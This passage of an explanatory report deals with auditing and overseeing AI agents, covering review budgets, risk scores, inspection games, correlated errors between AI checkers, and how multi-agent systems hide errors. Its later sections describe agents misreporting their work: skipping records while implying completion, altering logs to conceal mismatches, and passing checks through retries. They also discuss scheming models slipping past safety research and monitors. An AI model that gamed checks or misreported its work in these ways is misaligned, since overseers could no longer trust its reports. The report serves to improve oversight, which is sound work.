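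$L$ counts only avoidable losses, so it is usually smaller for an audit than for a review before the agent acts. But an audit can prevent repeats. If all 40 agents run on the same model with the same instructions, a fault in one probably exists in the others, so $L$ should include the future losses that a correction would prevent.

More actions will often pass this test than the reviewers can handle. The cost of a review is then the benefit of the review it displaces, which may be far more than $2. The company should rank its actions by $p \times d \times L$ per minute of review and work down the list until the time runs out. It should also subtract the expected cost of false alarms, since wrongly blocking a good payment causes a loss too.

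These estimates can lead to a lot of review when the risk score is poor. Turan's model of a tiring reviewer used data from a test of an automated guard. In that test, he set the penalty for stopping a safe action at 1 and the penalty for letting through one that should have been blocked at 50. With those weights, an action should go to a person if the chance that it should be blocked exceeds 2 percent. The policy with the lowest total penalty sent almost everything to a person, because the guard could avoid all misses only by also stopping nearly all the safe actions. Turan chose the weights and filled the test with hard cases, so ordinary work should need less review. But a score that cannot separate safe actions from dangerous ones will save little time in any setting.

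### What a risk score leaves out

If the company has a good risk score and three of the four harmful actions fall in the riskiest 360, reviewers with perfect detection catch three a day instead of an average of 0.72. Reviewing by risk should usually take most of the budget because it catches more harmful actions in the same 12 hours of work.

The fourth action looks routine, perhaps a payment to a genuine supplier for goods that never arrived. Under random sampling it had an 18 percent chance of review each day. Now it has none, even if the same fault recurs every day for a year. Such gaps are especially likely when the score comes from the same model that runs the agents, or a similar one, because that model may rate an action as safe for the same reason the agent chose it.

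The company can remedy this by choosing some reviews at random. Suppose it reviews the 300 riskiest actions, which still include the three obvious ones, and uses the other 60 reviews on a random sample of the remaining 1,700. The hidden action then has a 3.5 percent chance of review each day. If the fault recurs daily, the reviewers have about an even chance of seeing it within 20 working days and an 88 percent chance within 60.

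The random reviews also show how common harm could be among low-scoring actions. Twenty clean days give 1,200 clean reviews of these actions, which indicate that at most about four a day are harmful. Targeted reviews cannot give this limit, however many or few errors they find among high-scoring actions. A company with a new score probably needs to make a larger share of its reviews random than one whose random reviews have been clean for months. That share should never fall to zero, since the agents and their work will change.

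### Two agents with the same accuracy

Agents can provide a risk score themselves by stating how confident they are. Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, measured how much human review such a score requires. The team, mostly at the AI company Scale AI, gave 16 agent systems 750 questions about hospital records, such as whether a patient in intensive care developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. Each agent returned one of four verdicts and a confidence. A verdict stood if its confidence reached a threshold, and otherwise went to a human. The reliability of the whole arrangement is

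$$R = c \times a + (1-c) \times a_h$$

where $c$ is now the share of verdicts that stand, $a$ is the share of those that are right and $a_h$ is the share of reviewed cases that the human gets right.

The team chose each agent's threshold on half the cases and tested it on the other half. An agent qualified if the evidence showed, with 95 percent confidence, that its reliability was at least 76 percent. Two of the agents, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5, were almost equally accurate on their own, at 72.8 and 72.5 percent. But GPT-5.4 needed human review of 39.2 percent of cases to qualify, while Sonnet 5 needed it for 29.6 percent. With that review, Sonnet 5 also had the higher estimated reliability, at 85.6 percent against 82.8 percent.

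The difference came from how well each agent's confidence separated its right answers from its wrong ones. Given one right answer and one wrong one, Sonnet 5 was more confident in the right answer about 68 percent of the time, and GPT-5.4 about 60 percent, counting ties as half. For a deployer with limited review capacity, this can matter more than a small difference in accuracy. If the forty-agent company needed to review actions at these rates, it would have to read 592 a day with Sonnet 5 or 784 with GPT-5.4, both more than the 360 it can review.

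The comparison assumes that human reviewers would get 90 percent of the cases right, but Chatrath and colleagues did not have humans review them. By their calculation, GPT-5.4 would still qualify if reviewers got 80.5 percent right, and Sonnet 5 if they got 67.7 percent right. Even those rates are demanding, given that the programmers in the earlier experiment fixed fewer than half of the silent defects. The assumption also means that human review cannot bring these systems above 90 percent, however many cases people review.

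The review percentages also depend on the available thresholds. Qwen-3.7-Plus and MiniMax-M3 were equally accurate, and Qwen's confidence predicted its errors better, yet Qwen required review of 61.9 percent of cases and MiniMax only 33.9 percent. Qwen had no usable threshold close to the target, so it overshot to 87.4 percent reliability. Some of the gap between GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 5 could have a similar cause. The finding that equally accurate models can require different amounts of review seems solid, but the ten-point gap is specific to this test.

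The results imply that about 16 percent of the Sonnet 5 verdicts that stood were wrong, as were about 22 percent of GPT-5.4's. The agents made these mistakes with high confidence, so an audit that selects the least confident verdicts would never reach them. The Gemini models stated 100 percent confidence in up to 73 percent of cases, so a reviewer could not use confidence to choose among those cases. Gemini-3.1-Pro qualified only by sending every case to a human.

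The agent GLM-5.2 failed because of sampling error. It reached an estimated 76.2 percent reliability with only 10.9 percent review, but with 375 test cases, the lower confidence limit was 72.5 percent.

### Audits as a deterrent

The calculations so far assume that auditing does not change the number of harmful actions. With people, it often does. In *Crime and Punishment* (1974, first published in 1968), Becker assumes that a person commits an offence if she expects to gain more from it than from the alternatives. A small chance of a large penalty can then deter as well as a large chance of a small one. Becker pointed out that if offenders care only about the average outcome, society could save on enforcement by catching very few of them and punishing them very heavily. He also noted that people with experience of the courts tend to think the chance of conviction matters more than the punishment.

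Inspection games add an inspector who also responds to incentives. Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir (2002), in *Inspection games*, survey their use in arms control, accounting and environmental monitoring. Avenhaus (2004), in *Applications of Inspection Games*, solves a small one about ticket checks on public transport. The fare is $f$, the fine is $b$ and a check costs the operator $e$. Each cell shows the operator's payoff and then the passenger's:

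| | Passenger pays | Passenger dodges |
|---|---|---|
| Operator checks | $f-e,\ -f$ | $b-e,\ -b$ |
| Operator does not check | $f,\ -f$ | $0,\ 0$ |

No outcome is stable if each side always makes the same choice. If everyone pays, checks waste money, but without checks nobody has a reason to pay. In equilibrium, both sides choose at random, at rates that leave the other with nothing to gain by changing. A passenger is indifferent between paying and dodging when the expected fine equals the fare, so the operator checks with probability $f/b$. A check breaks even when the expected fine equals its cost, so passengers dodge with probability $e/b$.

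With a fare of $3, a fine of $60 and a cost of $1.50 per check, the operator checks 5 percent of passengers, and 2.5 percent dodge the fare. The share who dodge does not depend on the fare. If checks cost half as much, the operator would still check just as many passengers, but dodging would fall by half, because fewer dodgers would be enough to make a check worthwhile.

An operator can deter fare dodging better if it can commit in advance to a rate of inspection. If it announces that it will check slightly more than 5 percent of passengers, and they believe it, paying is cheaper than dodging for all of them, so nobody dodges. The operator earns almost the same as before. Avenhaus finds a similar benefit from credible announcements in a model of arms control in which inspectors sometimes raise false alarms.

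The checks still have to be a surprise. In 1997 Munich's ticket inspectors collected only about half of what they cost, and Avenhaus suspects that regular fare dodgers recognised them before they could check anyone. An auditor facing people who want to evade her should publish how often she checks but keep the selection unpredictable.

Deterrence also gets harder when inspectors miss violations. In Avenhaus's arms-control model, a violator gains $g$ if undetected and loses $s$ if caught, so with a probability of detection $q$ she complies when

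$$q \times s > (1-q) \times g$$

In the forty-agent company, 18 percent coverage and a 50 percent detection rate give any one harmful action a 9 percent chance of discovery. To deter the action, the penalty would have to be more than ten times the gain, or about 40 times at the testers' detection rate of 13.6 percent.

An auditor can also save effort by checking only the reports that someone has a reason to falsify. *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification* (Townsend, 1979) considers a contract in which one party privately learns how much a project has earned and owes the other a payment. In the best contract with fixed rules, she pays a set amount when earnings are high and submits to an audit only when they are low, because she gains nothing by overstating them. The paper assumes that audits never make mistakes, and shows that auditing at random can be better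 still.

With AI agents the direction would often reverse, because an agent trained to complete tasks has more to gain from falsely reporting success than from falsely reporting failure. The reports of success therefore need checking, but they are also most of the reports, so checking only those avoids far fewer checks than in Townsend's model. This strengthens the case for checking a random share.

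### Whether an AI agent can be deterred

An agent has no money to lose, so it cannot be fined like a fare dodger. The deployer has to penalize it in another way, such as by retraining the model or withdrawing permissions. A penalty deters an agent only if the agent expects it, prefers to avoid it and changes its actions as a result. Many of the harms that agents cause do not involve this kind of choice. An agent that shifts every label by one video frame by mistake will do so just as often if the deployer doubles the audit rate. Avenhaus notes that passengers who merely forget their passes make little difference to the ticket game, but the other passengers still weigh the fare against the fine. When every violation is a mistake, an audit can help the deployer find and repair harm but cannot deter it.

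Withdrawing a permission works even if the agent is indifferent to losing it, because the agent can no longer take the action. But it also burdens the deployer. The transport operator gains revenue from a fine, whereas a company that stops its agent from making payments must find another way to make them. Managers may therefore hesitate to impose the penalty, and an agent capable of planning around audits might learn that the threat is weak.

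Retraining doesn't require the agent to foresee anything either, and it can correct every copy of a model at once. But it can only discourage the harm that the audit catches. At a 9 percent chance of discovery, 91 percent of harmful actions pass as acceptable work, and training that rewards acceptable work rewards them too. Such training could teach a model to avoid only the kinds of harm that reviewers notice, or even to produce records that look better than the work.

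Deterrence probably works better on the people responsible for the agents than on the agents themselves. A supplier that could lose a contract, or an engineer who is accountable for an agent's permissions, can weigh the chance of an audit as Becker describes.

A deployer could test whether the threat of an audit deters the agents themselves by giving them the same tasks in a harmless test environment, telling them different audit rates and penalties, and counting the violations. If Becker's account fits, a higher audit rate should reduce violations only when a penalty is attached. If agents behave better at any mention of an audit, even without a penalty, the mention probably reminds them of the rules, and a deployer could get the same benefit by putting the reminder in the instructions.

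## How coordination between agents hides errors

Audits cannot deter honest mistakes, so someone has to find them, and agents that work together can make them harder to find. A person can compare a lone agent's answer with the material it started from, but when several agents build on each other's work, a mistake may reach her as an undisputed fact. It is then a hidden error, which means it leaves no sign in what the overseer normally sees. *MAESTRO* (2026), a test suite for multi-agent systems, found that runs often go wrong but still finish without a crash or any other hard error signal.

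### An early mistake becomes a fact

A job of 50 steps, each 99 percent reliable, succeeds only about 60 percent of the time (0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.605), assuming the steps fail independently and one failure spoils the result. For the job to succeed 95 percent of the time, each step must be about 99.9 percent reliable. A check after every step could achieve this if it caught and repaired nine in ten errors.

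How closely real work follows this arithmetic depends on how soon errors appear. Reid and colleagues point out that software errors tend to surface quickly, because a program can test the output. A long-range plan has no correct answer to compare it with, so an early error compounds over every later step.

In the AI Village, the empty file that seemed to confirm o3's invented contact list existed only because of o3's original claim. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) defines this kind of failure formally. An agent adopts a falsehood when it bases its own wrong answer on a falsehood in its context. Let $S(t)$ measure how far the falsehood has spread among the agents by round $t$. The agents have reached a false consensus if $S(t)$ stays above a chosen threshold for a chosen number of rounds. The duration requirement excludes mistakes that agents drop by themselves after a round or two, which don't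 need a person's attention.

In 74 of the 95 failed runs that Wang and colleagues studied, agents kept and reused false information. An agent, tool or verifier detected a problem in 29 runs, but no response fully removed the error. Typically, an agent changed its next action but kept the false information behind it, so the same loop recurred in a different form. Restoring the agent to its state just before the error would have been enough in 35 runs. In 56 others, the fault was in the plan, task description or stopping rule, so the restored agent would have repeated it. A person overriding agents may therefore have to correct the false information wherever the agents stored it, as well as roll them back.

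An agent that receives an error may amplify, weaken or correct it. *From Local Errors to System Failures* (Yu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) measured these responses in individual agents and used them to predict how errors would spread through whole systems. The predictions had a rank correlation of 0.84 with the outcomes, compared with 0.47 for a direct statistical regression. The experiments covered six ways of organising agents but only three base models, all from the Qwen family. If the method works more widely, a deployer could place its few checks after the agents that amplify errors most.

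### A doubt disappears in the handoff

In one run that Wang and colleagues describe, a verifying agent noted that some distances to gyms were "simulated", which should have disqualified them, but it still reported the gyms as verified. A person who read only the report would have had no reason to look further. In 14 other runs, an agent expressed uncertainty, for example by writing "please verify", and nobody acted on it.

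Leaving out an agent's doubt does more damage when a conclusion depends on several claims. Suppose a payment is correct only if the supplier is genuine, the goods arrived and the account number is right. Three agents each check one of these claims and are 80 percent sure it is true. If the claims are independent, the chance that all three are true is about 51 percent. But if each agent reports its claim as settled, the person who approves the payment won't learn from the reports that there is about a 49 percent chance that at least one claim is false.

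*Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a case from a forecasting experiment in which agents worked on a question in sequence. The later agents did not check whether the earlier ones had found any substantial evidence, and they turned thin evidence into a confident probability.

A survey, *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026), lists four ways a handoff can fail. Roughly, the message leaves something out (data gap), its terms change meaning (referential drift), its content arrives wrong (signal corruption), or the receiving agent cannot do what the message asks (capability gap). An agent that leaves out a doubt creates a data gap. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) describes another data gap, in which one agent did not tell another which format a username had to have. Someone can notice that gap because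 the login fails, but a missing doubt is harder to notice because the work usually goes more smoothly without it.

A deployer can reduce the problem by requiring agents to store a source and a level of confidence with every claim. Wang and colleagues used a language model to annotate the logs, and it labeled recording sources as the most direct remedy in 20 of the 95 runs, more than any other control. Nobody reran the tasks to see whether the remedy worked.

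### Agents agree because they are alike

Agents that run on the same model may agree only because they share its habits, so their agreement is less reason to trust a conclusion than agreement between people who reached it separately. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports several examples, including an experiment in which 30 agents started work on a game at the same moment and 18 of them gave their branch (a separate line of work on shared code) exactly the same name. In another experiment, agents had to get jobs through a system with limited bandwidth and had no other way to coordinate. They flooded it with programs that polled it 30 times a second. One run produced 2.4 million job requests, of which the system accepted 117.

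Agents that behave alike may choose the same branch name, which is a nuisance at worst, but they may also make the same mistake at the same time. Suppose each of 40 agents has a 1 percent chance per day of making a certain mistake. If they err independently, at least one makes it on about a third of days, and more than three hardly ever make it on the same day. If they always err together, none makes it on 99 days out of 100, and all 40 make it on the other day. The average is 0.4 mistakes a day in both cases. Two reviewers could handle the independent mistakes, but if all 40 agents erred together after a long quiet period, the reviewers would have more to stop and repair than they could manage.

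Anthropic expects agents in ordinary use to vary more than they did in these experiments, because they will have different histories and will not all be copies of Claude. It still expects agents facing the same situation to behave much more alike than people would.

### Two checkers with the same blind spot

Similarity is especially costly among agents whose job is to check. Suppose two AI checkers each examine every action, and each misses a share $m$ of the harmful ones. For a given harmful action, let $X$ equal 1 if the first checker misses it and 0 if not, and define $Y$ in the same way for the second. Let $q$ be the chance that both miss it. The covariance of $X$ and $Y$ is then $q - m^2$, and each has variance $m(1-m)$. Dividing the first by the second gives the correlation between their misses:

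$$\rho = \frac{q - m^2}{m(1-m)}$$

Solving for $q$ gives

$$q = m^2 + \rho\, m(1-m)$$

If each checker misses 10 percent and their misses are independent, $\rho$ is zero and both miss only 1 percent. If their misses correlate at 0.6, both miss 0.01 + 0.6 × 0.09, or 6.4 percent. The forty-agent company has 80 harmful actions in 20 working days, so its results would be:

| Correlation of misses | Harmful actions both miss | Expected number in 20 days | Harmful actions on which they disagree |
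|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 0.8 | 18.0% |
| 0.3 | 3.7% | 3.0 | 12.6% |
| 0.6 | 6.4% | 5.1 | 7.2% |
| 0.9 | 9.1% | 7.3 | 1.8% |

A company that sends its reviewers only the disputed cases, to save their attention, should worry about the last column. As the checkers become more alike, they disagree less, so the reviewers' queue gets shorter while more harmful actions get through. Managers could easily mistake the shorter queue for an improvement.

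Extra checkers may not help much. In a simple model where the correlation between checkers' errors is 0.6, all the checkers succeed or fail together in 60 percent of cases and act independently in the rest. If each checker misses 10 percent of harmful actions, three checkers jointly miss 6.04 percent, and adding more cannot bring the rate below 6 percent.

### How alike the models' errors are

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared how 71 models answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions on a Stanford leaderboard. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time. With three wrong options per question, random choice would give 33 percent. On a second leaderboard with 349 models, the rate was 42 percent, compared with 13 percent for random choice.

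The random baseline exaggerates the problem somewhat, because some wrong options are more plausible than others and even people answering independently would often choose the same one. But this cannot explain why pairs of models from the same company agreed on more of their errors than other pairs did. More accurate models also made more similar errors, even after Kim and colleagues adjusted for shared companies and, where they had the data, shared architectures.

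The 60 percent measures how often two models make the same mistake when both are wrong, whereas $\rho$ describes how often they are wrong together. Both matter when a checker solves the problem itself and compares answers, because it passes a wrong answer only if it has made the same mistake. Suppose the worker and the checker each get 10 percent of questions wrong. If they err independently and choose among three wrong options at random, about 0.3 percent of all answers are wrong and pass the check. With a correlation of 0.6 and a 60 percent chance of the same mistake, the share rises to 3.8 percent.

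Kim and colleagues also used strong models to judge other models' answers. Each judge overrated models less accurate than itself because it accepted wrong answers that matched its own. It underrated more accurate models because it rejected right answers to questions it had got wrong. A deployer that saves money by using an older model to check a newer one may therefore see good work rejected as well as shared mistakes approved.

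*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) builds on a measure called error consistency, which equals $\rho$ when two checkers have the same miss rate. Two independent checkers that are each right 90 percent of the time will both be right or both be wrong in 82 percent of cases. If their errors have a correlation of 0.6, this rises to 92.8 percent. The increase is 10.8 points out of a possible 18, which gives an error consistency of 0.6. The paper's refined version of the measure uses the probabilities that models assign to each answer and counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement.

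Across 130 models, Goel and colleagues found that more capable models made more similar mistakes, even when the models came from different developers. Nine models used as judges also gave higher scores to models that resembled them, after adjustment for accuracy. One large Qwen model judged a small Qwen model to be right 71 percent of the time and a large Llama model 67 percent. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, the small Qwen model had scored lower than the Llama model, 41 percent to 51 percent.

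*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports even higher correlations, from 0.74 to 0.82, between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. These figures are weaker evidence of shared blind spots than they seem. The study measured each error as the forecast minus the outcome, so two forecasters who answered 50 percent to every question would have perfectly correlated errors. Some answers may also have been in the models' training data.

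All this evidence comes from questions with known answers, and most of it from models that are now at least 18 months old. None of the three studies measured how often two checkers miss the same harmful action by an agent, so 0.6 remains an assumption. The evidence is still worrying, because a company that replaces both checkers with better models will probably lower each one's miss rate but may gain less from having a second one.

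### The agent who knows better

Agents can also reach a wrong consensus even when one of them holds the fact that would correct it. Anthropic tested this with a task that psychologists use on people. Groups of four agents chose between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts all four knew favoured the worse option, while individual agents held private facts that should have led the group to the better one. The agents discussed the choice and then voted.

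In groups of Mythos 5, the best model in the test, a majority of agents chose the better option in about 85 percent of 400 episodes. Groups of the other models did so in 17 to 36 percent, which is worse than tossing one coin for the whole group. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time, so the models could do the reasoning. The groups failed because agents did not mention facts that only they knew, or did not press them once the others seemed to agree. Groups of people make the same mistake, but a manager who reads that four AI analysts were unanimous may not expect it of them.

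*Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* reports a similar case from its forecasting experiment. One agent held a correct minority view but abandoned it when the agents criticised each other's forecasts. A person who saw only the final forecast would not have known that any agent had disagreed. Recording each agent's view before the discussion would preserve that information with little effort.

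Telling agents to take dissent more seriously will improve their decisions when a lone dissenter has the decisive fact, but worsen them when the dissenter is unreliable. In another of Anthropic's tests, an agent made decisions using reports from four scouts, one of which sometimes lied. As the lies became more frequent, Mythos 5 stayed near 85 percent accuracy, while the Sonnet models fell to 62 percent.

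Training may help agents share what they know. *Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards* (2026) describes small open models that were trained to disclose private facts. Some failures to use information became less common after the training, but failures of specification and system design affected about 88 percent of conversations both before and after it.

### Every part passes and the whole is wrong

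Suppose each agent in the forty-agent company may spend $1,000 a day from a shared account that holds $25,000. A checker that examines the agents one at a time finds that each has kept to its limit, yet together they can try to spend $40,000 in a day, which is $15,000 more than the account holds. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) makes the general point that components can interact to cause an accident even when each works as designed, so checking the components cannot replace checking the system.

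Checking combinations of agents takes more effort as the number of agents grows. Forty agents form 780 possible pairs and 80 agents form 3,160, so doubling the number of agents roughly quadruples the number of pairs in which a misunderstanding could occur. Most pairs in a real system never interact, but whoever checks the system has to know which ones do.

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, by Cemri and colleagues, describes a case in which agents wrote a chess program that passed every check but accepted invalid moves. Checking that the code runs will not reveal that the game lets a rook move diagonally. The paper places the case in a taxonomy of 14 failure modes in three groups: faults in system design, failures of coordination between agents, and failures to verify the work. The published version bases its categories on a close reading of 150 logs, and human experts largely agreed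 about what the logs showed. Researchers then used a language model to help apply the categories to more than 1,600 logs from seven systems.

*Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) later applied the taxonomy to newer models. With Gemini-3-Flash, incorrect verification appeared in 66 percent of failed runs and 14 percent of successful ones, the clearest difference between the two groups. The link is partly true by definition, because a run that approves its own wrong answer has both failed and verified incorrectly. Still, a "verified" message is weak evidence that the answer is right.

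Knowing that verification failed does not tell a deployer what to fix. Wang and colleagues labelled 44 runs as verification failures and traced them to five kinds of fault. In 16 runs an agent made a poor decision, in another 16 an agent made something up, and in six the handoff corrupted the task. If a manager agent passes on a different question from the one the user asked, a checker can answer that question correctly and still approve the wrong work. To catch this, the checker needs the user's original request as well as the manager's version.

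Errors are harder to see when agents work for different organisations. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) compares failures between such agents with those in the earlier taxonomy and finds some that the taxonomy doesn't include. For instance, an agent may never discover that another organisation's agent could do what it needs, and no single overseer can see both sides of that failure.

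### Correct studies, wrong conclusion

A person who receives only correct results can still combine them wrongly. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute, 2026) applies this to a plan in which AI agents do much of the research on whether the next generation of AI is safe. The paper assumes that the research agents are not trying to deceive anyone. The worry is that the next model might be scheming, meaning covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective.

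Researchers cannot safely measure this risk by deploying a dangerous model, so they must combine indirect evidence, such as honesty tests or experiments on weaker models, into an overall estimate. Each result may be correct within its stated uncertainty, but the errors are correlated because the studies share assumptions and methods, the agents share training, and the human reviewers share biases. Anyone who treats the results as independent will be too confident in the overall estimate.

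Bowkis and colleagues describe ten papers that each suggest the next model is not scheming but all rely on the same theory of how agents behave. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the chance of scheming was one in five before the research, and that each paper's result is three times as likely if the model is safe. If the papers were independent, their combined results would be 3¹⁰, or 59,049, times as likely if the model is safe, which would reduce the chance of scheming to about one in 236,000. Now suppose there is a 10 percent chance that the shared theory is wrong, in which case a scheming model would pass all ten tests as easily as a safe one. The papers together can then shift the odds by no more than a factor of ten, which leaves the chance of scheming at about 2.4 percent. Another hundred papers based on the same theory would not lower it. Research that cut the chance of the theory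 being wrong from 10 to 1 percent would lower the chance of scheming to about 0.25 percent.

One objection is that human science has the same problem. Physicists believed for decades in an ether that carried light before correcting the mistake. Bowkis and colleagues accept this and say that repeated testing corrects most errors in most fields, but they think safety research on very capable models is different because the decisive test may be the deployment itself. They also expect automation to make the problem worse, since agents trained alike may make more similar errors than human researchers do, and they can produce far more papers for somebody to combine.

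The paper shows that this kind of failure is possible but does not estimate how likely it is. The remedies it considers are incomplete. An agent could pick out a few key papers to simplify the calculations, but people would then have to trust its choice. Engineers who write safety cases use networks to map how pieces of evidence depend on each other, though these help only with dependencies somebody has identified. The paper also suggests having agents design a few new studies that capture the findings of a large body of research, so that people could check those studies properly.

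If ten agents report that a software update is safe, but all of them tested it on the same outdated copy of a database, their reports provide roughly as much evidence as one test. A manager would learn more by checking which assumptions the ten reports share than by requesting an eleventh.

### When coordination catches errors

A second agent can catch an error if it brings something the first one lacked, such as different information, methods or training, but someone must also act on its objection. Cemri and colleagues found that systems with verifying agents tended to fail less often, and that adding a check of the work against the overall goal, which the existing checks had left out, raised success by 15.6 percentage points. Wang and colleagues estimated that an independent judge who read the evidence the agents had ignored could have caught the error in 74 percent of their failed runs,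 although nobody has tested this by rerunning them.

Anthropic's experiment on finding security flaws shows what a group can gain from specialising. Anthropic had 45 agents with a shared forum search 15 open-source projects for flaws and review each other's findings. A separate agent made the final decision on each finding. With the model Mythos Preview, the group found 266 flaws, compared with 21 for agents that each searched an assigned area alone. The group also used about four times as many tokens (the small units of text that models process). About half of its findings were outside the areas assigned to the lone agents. Within the same directories, the two methods seemed to find similar numbers of flaws per token.

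The two methods found only 12 of the same flaws, so each found some that the other missed. The agents in the group had built their own tools and specialised in particular kinds of flaw. It is hard to tell how much the peer review contributed, because the experiment had no group without it.

The task also suited a group, because an agent that overlooked one flaw did not spoil anyone else's work. When Anthropic asked groups to build a game together, agents had to depend on each other's code, and the older models left most of their changes unmerged. Some newer models avoided conflicts by rarely editing each other's files. Only Sonnet 5 both shared code and got most of its changes accepted. Peer review is therefore likely to work best in systems where agents can divide the work cleanly, which are also the easiest for a person to check piece by piece.

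Differences between models can be useful even when one is weaker. Goel and colleagues had small models label examples, then trained larger models on those labels. The larger models' average accuracy rose from 75.1 to 82.5 percent, above the small models' 79.2 percent. They gained more on tasks where the two models had made different mistakes before this training.

A weaker checker can be the better choice for the same reason. If two checkers have different miss rates $m_1$ and $m_2$, the formula becomes

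$$q = m_1 m_2 + \rho\sqrt{m_1(1-m_1)\,m_2(1-m_2)}$$

Suppose the first checker misses 10 percent of harmful actions. Adding a similar one that also misses 10 percent, with an error correlation of 0.6, leaves 6.4 percent undetected. Adding instead one that misses 20 percent, with an error correlation of 0.1, leaves 3.2 percent. Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* recommends monitors from different model families for this reason, after incidents such as the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, in which an agent cited its peers' behaviour as grounds to continue. Using different families is a sensible start, but the leaderboard results suggest that models from different companies can still make the same mistakes.

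A second checker has to be good at the job as well as independent of the first. In Anthropic's experiment with permission prompts, the human testers and the automated check missed the same 110 of the 1,053 dangerous commands. Independent misses would have overlapped on about 100, so the correlation was only about 0.09. The testers still added very little to the check because they caught so few dangerous commands.

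A company can estimate how correlated two checkers' misses are by planting known errors and counting how many both checkers miss. If each checker misses about 10 percent of 200 planted errors, two joint misses would suggest that their misses are independent, and 13 would suggest a correlation of about 0.6. People have to prepare the errors, but the checkers do the reading, so the test takes little of the reviewers' time.

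## When agents learn to look compliant

A test with planted errors estimates how often checkers miss ordinary mistakes. Checkers may do worse when training or repeated attempts have shaped the work to pass their checks. The result is apparent compliance, behaviour that satisfies the check but not its purpose, whether or not the agent intends to deceive.

Suppose an agent in the forty-agent company has to match 200 invoices to delivery records before the company pays them. It reports that all 200 match, but 12 do not. If it misread a date format and matched the 12 to the wrong deliveries, it made an honest error. If it found 12 records hard to open, skipped them and wrote a summary implying that it had finished, it was pursuing apparent success. If it recognised the 12 mismatches and altered its log to hide them, that was deliberate deception.

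The manager gets the same report in all three cases, but each calls for a different response. If the agent made an honest error, it probably needs better information or a more capable model. If it pursued apparent success, it will tend to do so again until the company changes what it checks or rewards. If it deceived her on purpose, she can't rely on its records and should withdraw its permissions before she investigates.

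### Telling error from deception

The three explanations predict different things, at least roughly:

| Evidence | Honest error | Pursuit of apparent success | Deliberate deception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the faults are | In checked and unchecked parts alike | Mostly where nobody checks | Mostly where nobody checks |
| A surprise check of a new part | Finds faults at the usual rate | Finds more faults than usual | Finds more, unless the agent foresaw it |
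| A direct question to the agent | It repeats the mistake or finds it on a second look | It often admits the gap | It keeps to the false account |
| The log | No sign of hiding anything | Omissions and flattering summaries | Steps that make sense only as concealment |

The manager shouldn't rely on any one row. When an agent admits a gap after she asks, it may have known about the gap all along, or her question may have prompted it to look properly for the first time.

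She could also count how many errors make the work look more complete than it is, and how many make it look less complete. Suppose reviewers find 20 errors, and 18 make the work look more complete. If honest errors were equally likely to go either way, a result at least this lopsided in the agent's favour would occur about once in 5,000 samples. But the sample has to come from work that has not yet gone through the check, because a check that sends back unfinished-looking work removes the errors that make work look less complete. Most of the errors left in accepted work will then favour the agent, even if it has no tendency to make its work look more complete than it is.

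### Retrying until the check passes

A check can accept flawed work even if the agents learn nothing. Suppose a company gives its agents 1,000 tasks, and they do sound work on 700 and flawed work on 300. An automated check that passes all the sound work and 20 percent of the flawed work will accept 760 results, of which 60, or 7.9 percent, are flawed.

Now suppose the software sends each rejected task back to the agent, up to five attempts in all. The chance that a flawed task passes at least once is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67 percent:

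| Attempts allowed | Results accepted | Flawed results among them | Flawed share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 760 | 60 | 7.9% |
| 2 | 808 | 108 | 13.4% |
| 3 | 846 | 146 | 17.3% |
| 5 | 902 | 202 | 22.4% |
| No limit | 1,000 | 300 | 30.0% |

The agents do no more tasks properly than before, but their results look better. The acceptance rate rises from 76 to 90 percent, and the number of tasks ending in a rejection that a person might look into falls from 240 to 98.

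The calculation assumes that the agents never produce sound work on those 300 tasks, and that each flawed attempt has an independent 20 percent chance of passing. If the agent repeated the same flaw and the check always treated it the same way, retrying would change nothing. If each attempt had a fresh 70 percent chance of being sound, retrying would give the company more sound work and the flawed share would stay at 7.9 percent. Retrying is worse than the table suggests if the agent uses each rejection to make its work look better without fixing it. If a flawed attempt's chance of passing rose from 20 to 30, 40, 50 and then 60 percent, the flawed share would reach 28.6 percent after five attempts.

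Real systems probably mix all of these, so a company should record how many attempts each result took. In the example, sound work always passes the first time, so all 142 results accepted after a rejection are flawed. In practice, a check also rejects some sound work and agents fix some faults, so some results accepted after a rejection would be sound. Reviewers could still sensibly start with the results that took more than one attempt, and software can count attempts with almost no extra work.

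Choosing among parallel attempts has a similar effect. If five agents do the same task and the company keeps the result that looks best, it favours the agent best at making its work look good, which may not be the agent that did the best work.

### Rewarding what the check can see

Goodhart's law holds that a measure becomes less reliable once people make it a target. Retrying and selection apply this to single results, while training applies it to the model itself. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. If some work scored high only because it looked good, the model becomes more likely to produce such work wherever it is used, including for deployers who have never seen the grader.

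A workplace version of the problem is the subject of *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991) by the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom. They consider a worker with several tasks, some of which her employer can measure better than others. Teachers paid according to test scores, for instance, may spend less time on curiosity and creative thinking, which the tests don't cover. Suppose a unit of effort on the measured task is worth $B_1$ to the employer and a unit on the unmeasured task is worth $B_2$. For every extra unit that the worker puts into the measured task, she withdraws $s$ units from the other. Leaving aside her dislike of uncertain pay, which the full model includes, the best reward per unit of measured effort is

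$$\alpha = B_1 - s B_2$$

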